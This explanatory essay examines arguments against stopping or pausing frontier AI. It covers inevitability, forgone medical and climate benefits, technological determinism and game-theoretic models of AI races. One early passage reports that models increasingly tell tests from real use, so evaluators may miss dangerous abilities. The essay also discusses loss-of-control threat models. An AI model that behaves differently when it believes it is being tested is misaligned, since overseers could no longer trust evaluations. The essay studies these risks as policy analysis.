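# The arguments that AI development is inevitable and that stopping it would cost too much

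## What the arguments claim and what stopping AI could mean

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have called for stopping, pausing or slowing the development of the most capable AI. Three replies are common. The first is that nobody can stop AI, so trying is a waste of effort or worse. The second is that stopping would give up benefits, above all in medicine, that outweigh the dangers. The third is that the world needs advanced AI to deal with climate change and other threats. How well each reply applies depends on what "stopping AI" means, and people use the phrase for policies ranging from a six-month delay in training the largest models to a worldwide treaty with no end date.

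### The technology and its risks

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. Developers train them by running huge amounts of data through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, which a program changes little by little until the outputs improve. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

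Part of that money pays for compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Engineers often measure compute in operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. A large training run takes so many operations that engineers write the total as a power of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though writers set different thresholds for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring this with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) requires high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. A highly intelligent system that needs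 constant supervision is not AGI by this standard, and Aguirre would allow people to build it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field.

The calls to stop rest on several dangers, which Bengio and colleagues sort by cause. People can misuse AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons. AI can also malfunction, in ways that range from inventing facts to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Wide use can itself do harm, for instance by destroying jobs or weakening people's judgement. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills. They also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers might miss a dangerous ability.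 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar list seven months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. Many campaigners also warn of human extinction.

### Five policies under one name

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, an early researcher on the subject, wrote that slowing AI down could mean a general fall in funding, a move of people and money from risky projects to other ones, or a stop to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The public proposals since then fall into five rough kinds.

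**Pacing**, the mildest option, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei asked for this in his September essay, and in a July 2026 letter more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the tools to do it, but not for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

**A pause** stops development for a limited time or until a stated condition is met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories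 did not agree to pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 31,000 people signed. The institute stressed that it did not want to pause AI development in general. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a threshold of total computation, which it considered a good proxy for a system's power. It also conceded that the governance it hoped for would take longer than six months.

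The campaign group PauseAI proposes a pause with no set end date. Developers could train general AI systems beyond GPT-4's level only if they could guarantee safety. One of the group's markers for that level is 10²⁵ operations used in training. If nobody could ever guarantee safety, the pause would amount to a permanent halt.

**A halt** ends the development of more capable AI and sets no date for resuming it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argue that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. On the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* turns the proposal into numbers, which they describe as best guesses:

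- States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's marker, and further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- Developers would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse them. Smaller runs would need no approval.
- Any cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to stand in a declared facility under the agency's monitoring.
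- The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The draft treaty also restricts some AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty would have unlimited duration, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The halt they ask for is therefore indefinite but probably not meant to be permanent.

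**A ban on superintelligence alone** would leave existing AI lawful, along with much AI that is better than today's. The Future of Life Institute called for such a ban in October 2025 in its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The ban would be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and when the public firmly supports building it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015 names. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reported a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is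 safe and controllable.

Even the signatories do not all describe the statement the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it lacked any detail on how to carry out a moratorium, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted. One such detail is which activities to forbid, since nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. For that reason Yudkowsky and Soares, whose treaty also targets superintelligence, would forbid activities that materially advance toward it. In practice, a ban meant only for superintelligence may therefore halt frontier AI development.

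**Redirection** shifts AI development towards narrower or more controllable systems. Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which could be extremely capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. To keep developers from building systems that combine all three, he proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm such systems cause. His version of redirection therefore includes a ban, but someone could also favour redirection without one and simply spend public money on AI for medicine or energy.

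### The arguments as premises

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei came close to laying out the inevitability argument step by step. The version below also spells out the last steps.

1. Advanced AI offers so much wealth and military power that many companies and states have strong reasons to build it.
2. Nobody can prevent all of them. If one company stops, others carry on; if all the companies in democratic countries stop, authoritarian countries carry on, and no one has the means to enforce a ban on them.
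3. So somebody will build advanced AI whatever any single company or government decides.
4. An attempt to stop it is therefore futile, or harmful because it hands the lead to less careful builders.
5. So nobody should try to stop it.

Amodei added a technical reason for believing that others would follow. He wrote that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computation, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. The claim that trying to stop or slow AI is "futile" needs different support from the claim that it is "harmful", and a person could accept either without the other. Grace records both among the objections she had heard. In the first, the effort only delays AI by a few years and the outcome is the same. In the second, a slowdown mostly affects the United States and the most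 careful companies, which lets reckless developers elsewhere determine the outcome.

The benefits argument starts from what AI could do for people. "Expected" here means weighted by probability, so a benefit counts for less if it is less likely.

1. Advanced AI could bring very large benefits, such as cures for most diseases, longer lives and faster economic growth.
2. The expected benefits exceed the expected harm.
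3. Stopping AI would forgo those benefits.
4. No safer route would yield them.
5. So the world should not stop AI.

Bostrom and Amodei both grant that the risks of AI are serious, but they argue that refusing to build it would harm people too. Bostrom puts this most sharply, arguing that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father died of an illness that became curable only a few years later.

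The climate argument has the same shape, but the benefit is the removal of a danger.

1. Climate change is a serious danger.
2. Advanced AI would reduce it substantially, and in time.
3. Other means would not.
4. So stopping AI would leave the world exposed to a danger that it could have reduced.

Technology executives have supplied most of the material for the argument against halting AI development. In a 2024 essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI, as Elsayed-Ali (2025) recounts. A month later, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, whether the world could meet both AI's energy demand and its climate goals. According to ITPro, Schmidt answered that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people are not organised to do it, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain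 AI and still have the problem. He was talking about electricity for data centres, but the argument against a halt applies his reasoning to whether AI development should stop, which he had not been asked. Others extend the argument beyond the climate. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right aims could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons.

### Which policies each argument reaches

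If the inevitability argument is sound, it rules out a permanent halt, because somebody will sooner or later build what the others have given up, and it rules out a lasting ban on superintelligence for the same reason. It doesn't rule out a pause or pacing, because people who ask for these want time, and advanced AI could be inevitable and still be delayed. The Future of Life Institute relied on this in 2023 when it answered worries about foreign competition by saying that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. To defeat either policy, a believer in inevitability also has to argue that nobody can delay AI by a useful amount. Amodei partly argued this in January 2026, when he called both stopping and "substantially slowing" the technology untenable. He left room only for a slight moderation, which he thought would be possible for democracies if they denied chips to autocracies.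 The inevitability argument doesn't count against redirecting money to narrower tools, but it does count against Aguirre's caps on compute, which would need worldwide enforcement that the argument assumes nobody can provide.

The benefits argument is stronger against longer stops. One objection on Grace's list, that people would have to go without powerful AI until the sun swallows the Earth, applies only to a permanent halt. A pause or pacing would delay the benefits, though someone who is gravely ill may die before they arrive. Bostrom himself recommends, for many settings of his models, a quick approach to AGI followed by a brief pause before full deployment. A ban on superintelligence gives up only the benefits that need superintelligence. The argument against redirection assumes that no safer route to the benefits exists. Aguirre disputes this, maintaining that Tool AI can revolutionise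 medicine and speed up science. An opponent of his therefore has to name benefits that such tools could not deliver.

The argument that AI is needed to address climate change in time depends largely on how long AI is stopped and which kind. A six-month pause would delay AI's contribution by about six months, while a halt of several decades could remove it for the whole period in which it was meant to help. The backers of the 2025 statement want controllable tools for specific problems, and Hardin names energy as one of the fields. If such tools can do the climate work, the argument is not an objection to redirecting AI development or banning superintelligence. It might not even be an objection to the draft treaty, which also makes exceptions for other activities that the agency's director-general deems safe. A large model for designing batteries could in principle get permission.

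## Technological determinism: whether AI will be built whatever people choose

The inevitability argument depends on the premise that somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one company or government decides. That premise often rests on some form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and largely determines how society develops. Textbooks such as LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* distinguish hard determinism, in which technology governs social structures and activities, from soft determinism, in which technology drives progress but people may still decide some of the social results. Academic opinion is hostile to the hard version. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society affect each other, has "conclusively rejected" determinism. But they mean the idea that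 technology alone shapes society, which a person could reject while still thinking that nobody can stop AI.

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

- People will build advanced AI eventually.
- People will build it by about a certain date.
- It will take a certain form, such as agents that replace workers instead of tools that help them.
- It will have certain social effects, such as mass unemployment or great wealth.

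People who call AI inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, or that the date it arrives, its form or its social effects are fixed. These claims need different evidence and count against different policies. The claim that AI will arrive eventually counts only against a permanent halt. Someone who opposes a pause has to argue that the date is fixed, someone who opposes redirecting AI development has to argue that its form is fixed, and someone who thinks it is useless to regulate how companies use AI has to argue that its social effects are fixed.

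### The case that the future is already written

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, have made a bold recent defence of determinism about AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain who chooses a course. People can put barriers in the way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now.

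The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, the next step follows quickly, and several people often take it at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

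Their other historical evidence comes from societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, money, a concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society finds in the end.

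They know that governments have held some technologies back, but they argue that nobody can forgo one that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Countries can do without nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. In their view, AI is also too advantageous to forgo, because a machine could in principle perform any task. They also argue that full automation will beat tools that assist people, since a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without a cleaner.

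This is a serious case, but its parts support different claims. The comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards is evidence only about what societies eventually develop, since two societies can converge over thousands of years and still reach a given invention centuries apart. Simultaneous invention is evidence about when inventions are made, or at least about how soon someone makes them once they become possible. The cleaning example concerns the form AI takes. Social effects get only a short passage about cures, abundance and greater happiness, with little argument behind it.

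Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. They write that only forgoing it entirely seems beyond human power. They also want to speed up automation, and they end by inviting software engineers to join them. If engineers can make automation arrive sooner, its timing isn't fixed.

### How often inventors duplicate one another

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus, the theory of natural selection and the telephone. They concluded from these cases that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes one of their examples: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

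The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, meaning that more than one person makes them independently. He thought discoveries made by only one person were the exceptions that needed explaining. One of his examples was the chemist Henry Cavendish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death and that other scientists rediscovered them.

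Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support, but he attached a condition that matters a great deal for a halt. Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to the problem. Nobody knows how many investigators it takes. If funders cut the number far enough, he warned, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. He was worried about grant-makers who wanted to avoid paying for the same research twice, but a campaigner for a pause could read the warning as a way to delay AI.

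Lists of examples also can't show how common duplication is, because nobody compiled them from a complete set of inventions. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, published on New Things Under the Sun, collects studies that estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology between 1999 and 2017 found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. The rate for US patents was far lower, about 0.02% of applications.

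Clancy then asked what such rates would mean if the original researcher gave up. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing the idea each year, it will more likely than not stay unpublished for twenty years, with a probability of 67% at the lower rate (0.98²⁰) and 54% at the higher one (0.97²⁰). But this calculation treats all ideas alike, and Clancy thinks people duplicate one another much more often when they know in advance that an idea will be important.

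Brian Potter's figures fit that view. His *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) examines about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found some kind of parallel effort, even if only a workable description, for 105 of them. For 72, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Advanced AI is far more like these inventions than like an average scientific paper, because everybody in the field knows what it could be worth. The 38% figure may understate how often someone else would have succeeded without the first inventor, because rivals usually stop trying when they hear of a success. But the sample includes only inventions that somebody made, so it can't show how many possible inventions nobody made, and strict determinism requires that number to be close to zero.

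Periods when scientists lost contact with one another provide another test of determinism. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists on each side largely stopped citing the other side's papers, and the topics of their papers drifted apart year by year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. After it ended, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Both groups were capable and had much the same mathematics to build on, so a second group can have the knowledge needed for a result for decades before finding that result.

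### What the telephone shows

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth.

If Bell had given up a month earlier, Gray or somebody else would probably have produced a telephone not long afterwards. Even here there is some doubt, because Potter found it hard to say whether Gray had seriously tried to develop a telephone or had only described one. But the coincidence is good evidence that the date of the telephone's invention did not depend much on Bell.

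Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray were both working on the telephone in 1876, so if one had stopped, the other could still have invented it. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so their example doesn't show what would have happened if every industrial country had banned research on sending speech by wire, which could have stopped both.

If *n* teams work independently and each has a probability *p* of succeeding by a given date, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if ten teams each have a 30% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 97%, and it is still 96% if one team drops out. But if a rule that binds every team cuts each one's chance to 3%, the probability falls to 26%. Simultaneous invention shows that removing one team often hardly matters, but it is not evidence about the effect of a common rule.

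The number of teams matters too. Bell and Gray needed a workshop, some wire and a few helpers, but training frontier AI requires data centres that cost billions of dollars and large numbers of specialised chips, which means far fewer groups can try. If three teams each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, and losing one team lowers it to 51%. Large facilities are also easier for a government to find than a workshop, though that doesn't show that governments could enforce a ban on using them.

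A determinist can reasonably reply that AI gets cheaper to build over time, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. A model that only a few companies can train today may later be within reach of hundreds. This supports the claim that somebody will build it eventually, but it doesn't show that it would arrive just as soon if the few companies able to build it first stopped.

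### Bostrom's conjecture and its proviso

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version of the claim that possible technologies will eventually be developed, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

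Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up first where it is poured, but the whole box fills if the pouring goes on long enough. Similarly, funders can bring some capabilities forward and leave others for later, but researchers eventually develop the neglected ones too, either by another route or because general progress has advanced so far that they take very little effort.

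The conjecture assumes that people continue doing research, and they could stop, so it doesn't support the idea that AI will arrive whatever people do. But the assumption is about science and technology as a whole. A treaty that banned frontier AI and left physics, neuroscience and chip-making alone would not end that broader effort. If the conjecture is true, such a treaty would fail eventually, perhaps because AI had become cheap enough for a small group to build in secret.

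Bostrom does not present the conjecture as a law. It would be false if some capability were too hard to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people never developed some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent ban would be an example of the second case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail has assumed the answer. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes one way this might happen, in which a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance chooses to keep things as they are. Few supporters of a halt would want that system, but calling AI "inevitable" ignores the possibility.

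The conjecture also doesn't specify when a technology will be developed. Bostrom remarks that it may be very hard to know where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to know that she will have arrived after five. The short-term uncertainty matters a great deal in the debate over AI, because most proposals to pause or slow it concern years or decades. Even if people will one day know how to build superintelligence, Bostrom's argument leaves open whether they will switch it on.

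### Competition as the cause

Anyone who thinks AI is inevitable must explain what makes people build technology they could choose not to build. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner agreed that technology advances in a largely fixed sequence, and he too cited simultaneous invention. But he thought determinism was mainly a problem of a particular historical period, in which markets had unleashed technical change and the institutions that might guide it were still rudimentary. On this softer view, the force of technology depends partly on how weak those institutions are, and people can strengthen them.

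Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed a more exact mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people choose their technologies but live in groups that compete economically and militarily. A group that rejects a powerful technology may lose wealth or wars to groups that adopt it, or may adopt it too to avoid losing. Technologies that bring an advantage therefore spread over time, much as useful traits spread through natural selection, even though no individual choice was forced. The pattern should be clearest over long periods, across many societies and where competition is fierce.

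Dafoe's account improves on the metaphor of the stream because it names the conditions under which technology follows a set course. It also makes the claim easier to test. Luke Drago, who also runs an AI start-up, complains in *Technocalvinism* (2025) that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable, because if people did not develop a possible technology, a believer can always say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair unless someone measures the advantage separately. With Dafoe's mechanism, one can ask beforehand how large the advantage is, how quickly it comes and how strongly rivals are competing. For AI, the answers seem to favour the determinist, since the expected gains are enormous and both companies and states compete for them. But agreements could change this situation, and how far rivals can agree is a question for models of races.

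Drago also argues that people can steer the order in which technologies arrive. His examples include wind and solar power, which governments subsidised for years before either could compete with coal, and modern AI. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. The size of that effect is a guess, but the examples are evidence against the idea that AI's arrival date is fixed. They are weaker evidence that people could delay AI, because one determined group can speed up a technology, but slowing it down requires persuading or forcing nearly everyone who could build it.

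### The form AI takes and what it does to society

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, the form it takes might not be certain. Drago uses Mechanize's own example against it. The Aztecs knew the wheel and put it on toys, but they did not use it for transport. Some historians blame a shortage of suitable animals. Drago answers that handcarts need no animals, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo rather than pull carts. So a society can have an invention and leave its most useful form undeveloped for centuries. The example is less helpful for predicting AI, because the Aztecs had no neighbour with carts to compete against until the Spanish arrived and brought the wheel with them.

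The argument that full automation will beat tools assumes that buyers will choose whatever produces most at the lowest cost. That may be true of cleaning rooms, but customers, courts and voters may insist on a human doctor or judge, and a law can make a company pay for harm that its AI agents cause. Such rules change which form of AI is profitable. Competition between countries would press governments to weaken them, so people probably have less choice over the form AI takes than the wheel example suggests, but more than Mechanize allows.

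Some determinists are far more pessimistic than Mechanize about social effects. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the essay, argues that the way a society produces things shapes how it treats its members. For example, farming with heavy ploughs rewards physical strength and tends to produce more patriarchal societies than farming with hoes. By the same logic, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well. Anyone who takes determinism seriously should therefore worry about automation rather than assume it will make everybody better off.

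The same reply includes an example of how an inevitable outcome can come about in different ways. The writer thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. In *human agency at stake*, another response to the debate, a writer accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can change who controls the machines, and therefore whether the gains go to a few owners or to everybody.

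In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies bring particular political arrangements with them. His clearest example is the atomic bomb, which requires a strict chain of command in any country that has one. He also held that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because habits and investments later make it hard to change course. If superintelligence resembles the bomb in this respect, people can't count on building it first and choosing its effects later, so their most important choice would be whether and when to build it.

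### Why determinism is not fatalism

Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix what happens, while fatalism is the view that the same thing will happen whatever people do. The two are easy to confuse, but only fatalism would make efforts to stop AI pointless.

Ancient philosophers called this confusion the lazy argument. By this argument, a sick man needn't call a doctor, because he is fated either to recover or to die and will do so whether or not he calls one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, himself a determinist, replied that the man may be fated to recover because he calls the doctor, in which case his decision has causes but is also one of the causes of his recovery.

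Suppose the state of the world today, including what officials, engineers and campaigners are about to decide, fully determines whether anybody builds superintelligence. It doesn't follow that superintelligence would arrive if they decided otherwise, because their decisions are among the causes, and different causes could have a different result. A determinist can even believe that governments are certain to stop AI because campaigners will persuade them to.

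To justify fatalism, one has to show that the outcome would be the same whatever people chose. This is sometimes true of a single actor's choices. If Alexander Graham Bell had stopped working on the telephone, Elisha Gray could have developed it instead, and an AI company with several close rivals may be right that its withdrawal would delay AI by only a few months. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that builders who reason this way are still not "innocent agents of gravity", because speeding AI up leaves society less time to prepare.

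Even if AI would arrive without any one developer, it doesn't follow that it would arrive if all of them stopped. Each of five companies may truthfully say that AI would arrive without it, but only because the other four would keep developing it.

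## Competition between companies and between states

Competitors who see the danger of advanced AI, and would rather build it more slowly, may all carry on if each expects the others to. This race argument is the main support for the second premise of the inevitability argument, that nobody can prevent every company and state from building advanced AI. Many people inside the companies accept it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

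### A race between two developers

The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace or to race. Each cell below shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
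| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. So even if neither is greedy or careless, both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by pacing.

These payoffs leave out the danger that racing poses to everybody, which is the reason for slowing down. Suppose each developer loses an extra L whenever at least one of them races, where L is the expected damage from accidents, misuse or loss of control. Two developers who pace still get 3 each, but a lone racer gets 4 − L while the other developer gets 1 − L, and two racers get 2 − L each.

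Against a rival who paces, a developer gets 3 by pacing and 4 − L by racing, so racing is better only when L is below 1. If L is 0.5, for example, racing brings 3.5, but if L is 2, it brings only 2. Against a rival who races, racing is always better by 1, because the shared loss happens either way. Once L exceeds 1, the dilemma therefore becomes a coordination problem, in which each developer does best by matching the other. The game then has two stable outcomes, one in which both pace and one in which both race, because neither developer can gain by switching alone.

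How much trust they need depends on the danger. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing has the higher expected payoff for A when *q* > 1/L. A must be more than 80% sure that B will pace if L = 1.25, but only more than 25% sure if L = 4. A developer that is very worried about AI can therefore expect to do better by pacing even if it doesn't much trust its rival.

But both have to see the danger. If B estimates L at 0.5, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too, even if A estimates L at 4. The economist Wu Ge makes a similar point about great powers in *AI降速之辨* (2026), a Caixin column on the slowdown debate. He writes that past arms races escalated, and that the rivals settled into stable cooperation only after the risk passed a certain threshold. He thinks the rivalry over AI is still at an early stage.

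The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers are more dangerous than one, perhaps because each cuts corners to beat the other, each loses an extra amount when both race. If that amount is more than 1, pacing is better even against a rival who races.

Repetition can also help. Suppose the developers play the original game, without L, repeatedly, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A developer that races first gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one, instead of 3 every time. This benefits the developer only if it values the next round less than half as much as the present one. But the threat of retaliation fails if winning one round gives the winner so much power that there is no next round, and many people who expect superintelligence think it would give the winner that much power.

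### How rivals and information change the danger

In the two-player example, L is an assumed number. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger results from the competition. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI does no harm, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

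A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of *n* teams then chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, which means a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams each choose 0.2, which means an 80% risk. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, but the precautions still set the team back by the same amount.

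In this example, the average risk rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five if each team learns its own capability but not the others'. Teams that learn they are weak take fewer precautions to make up for it, and even the strongest possible team takes no more than it would have without knowing its capability. If every team knows every team's capability, the average risks are the same, but the risk in each race depends on how close it is. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk, while one that is 0.05 ahead runs a 95% risk.

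Lower enmity reduces the danger. If the two ignorant teams mind a rival's safe victory only half as much as a disaster, they take full precautions and the risk falls from 50% to zero. In the debate about China, the people who most fear a Chinese victory are describing high enmity. Their fear may be justified, but in the model it also makes the race more dangerous.

The model doesn't include agreements. Its teams each choose once, and they can't negotiate or monitor one another. It gives a reason to worry about publishing how close the race is, but it isn't evidence against letting rivals check whether the others are keeping their promises.

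### Grace's objection to the arms race comparison

Grace objected in 2022 that people had come to see AI development as an arms race without checking whether the payoffs fit. In her version of an ordinary arms race, a player gives up one unit to build weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. A player who builds alone gains 9 and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither builds, nothing changes, so each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

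She then considers what she calls the suicide race, in which everybody loses 10 units if anybody builds, because the thing they build destroys them all. A builder now loses 11 and a player who abstains loses 10, so nobody has a reason to build, even if the other player is building. She concludes that anyone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death has no reason to race just because others are building it.

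Few people are that pessimistic, so she also works out a game with a 50% chance of doom. In this game, building alone brings an expected loss of 1, and abstaining while the other builds brings a loss of 10. If both build, each expects to lose 6. Each player's best choice is to do what the other does. This is the same coordination problem as in the first example when L exceeds 1.

With Grace's payoffs, the game is an arms race if the chance that AI destroys humanity is below 45%, and a coordination problem if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build AI. She stresses that she made the numbers up and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss is a hundred units instead of ten, the arms race ends at a risk of about 8%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the risk at 5% to 10%. With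 the larger loss, someone who accepts these estimates could reasonably see either an arms race or a coordination problem.

Grace's friends replied that if others are going to build AI anyway, and there is even a small chance of surviving it, whose values shape the future matters enormously, so it is worth racing to be first. Grace built a spreadsheet model to test this idea. In one scenario, the opponent puts everything into speed, unaligned AI carries a 7% risk of doom, and half of the player's safety work also benefits the opponent. A player who concentrates on safety has no chance of winning, but working only on safety is still the best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. Other plausible settings favour speed. Grace claims only that the answer is not obvious, which the model supports.

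The scenario depends heavily on safety work reaching a rival. A laboratory can publish its methods, but it can't make the rival use them.

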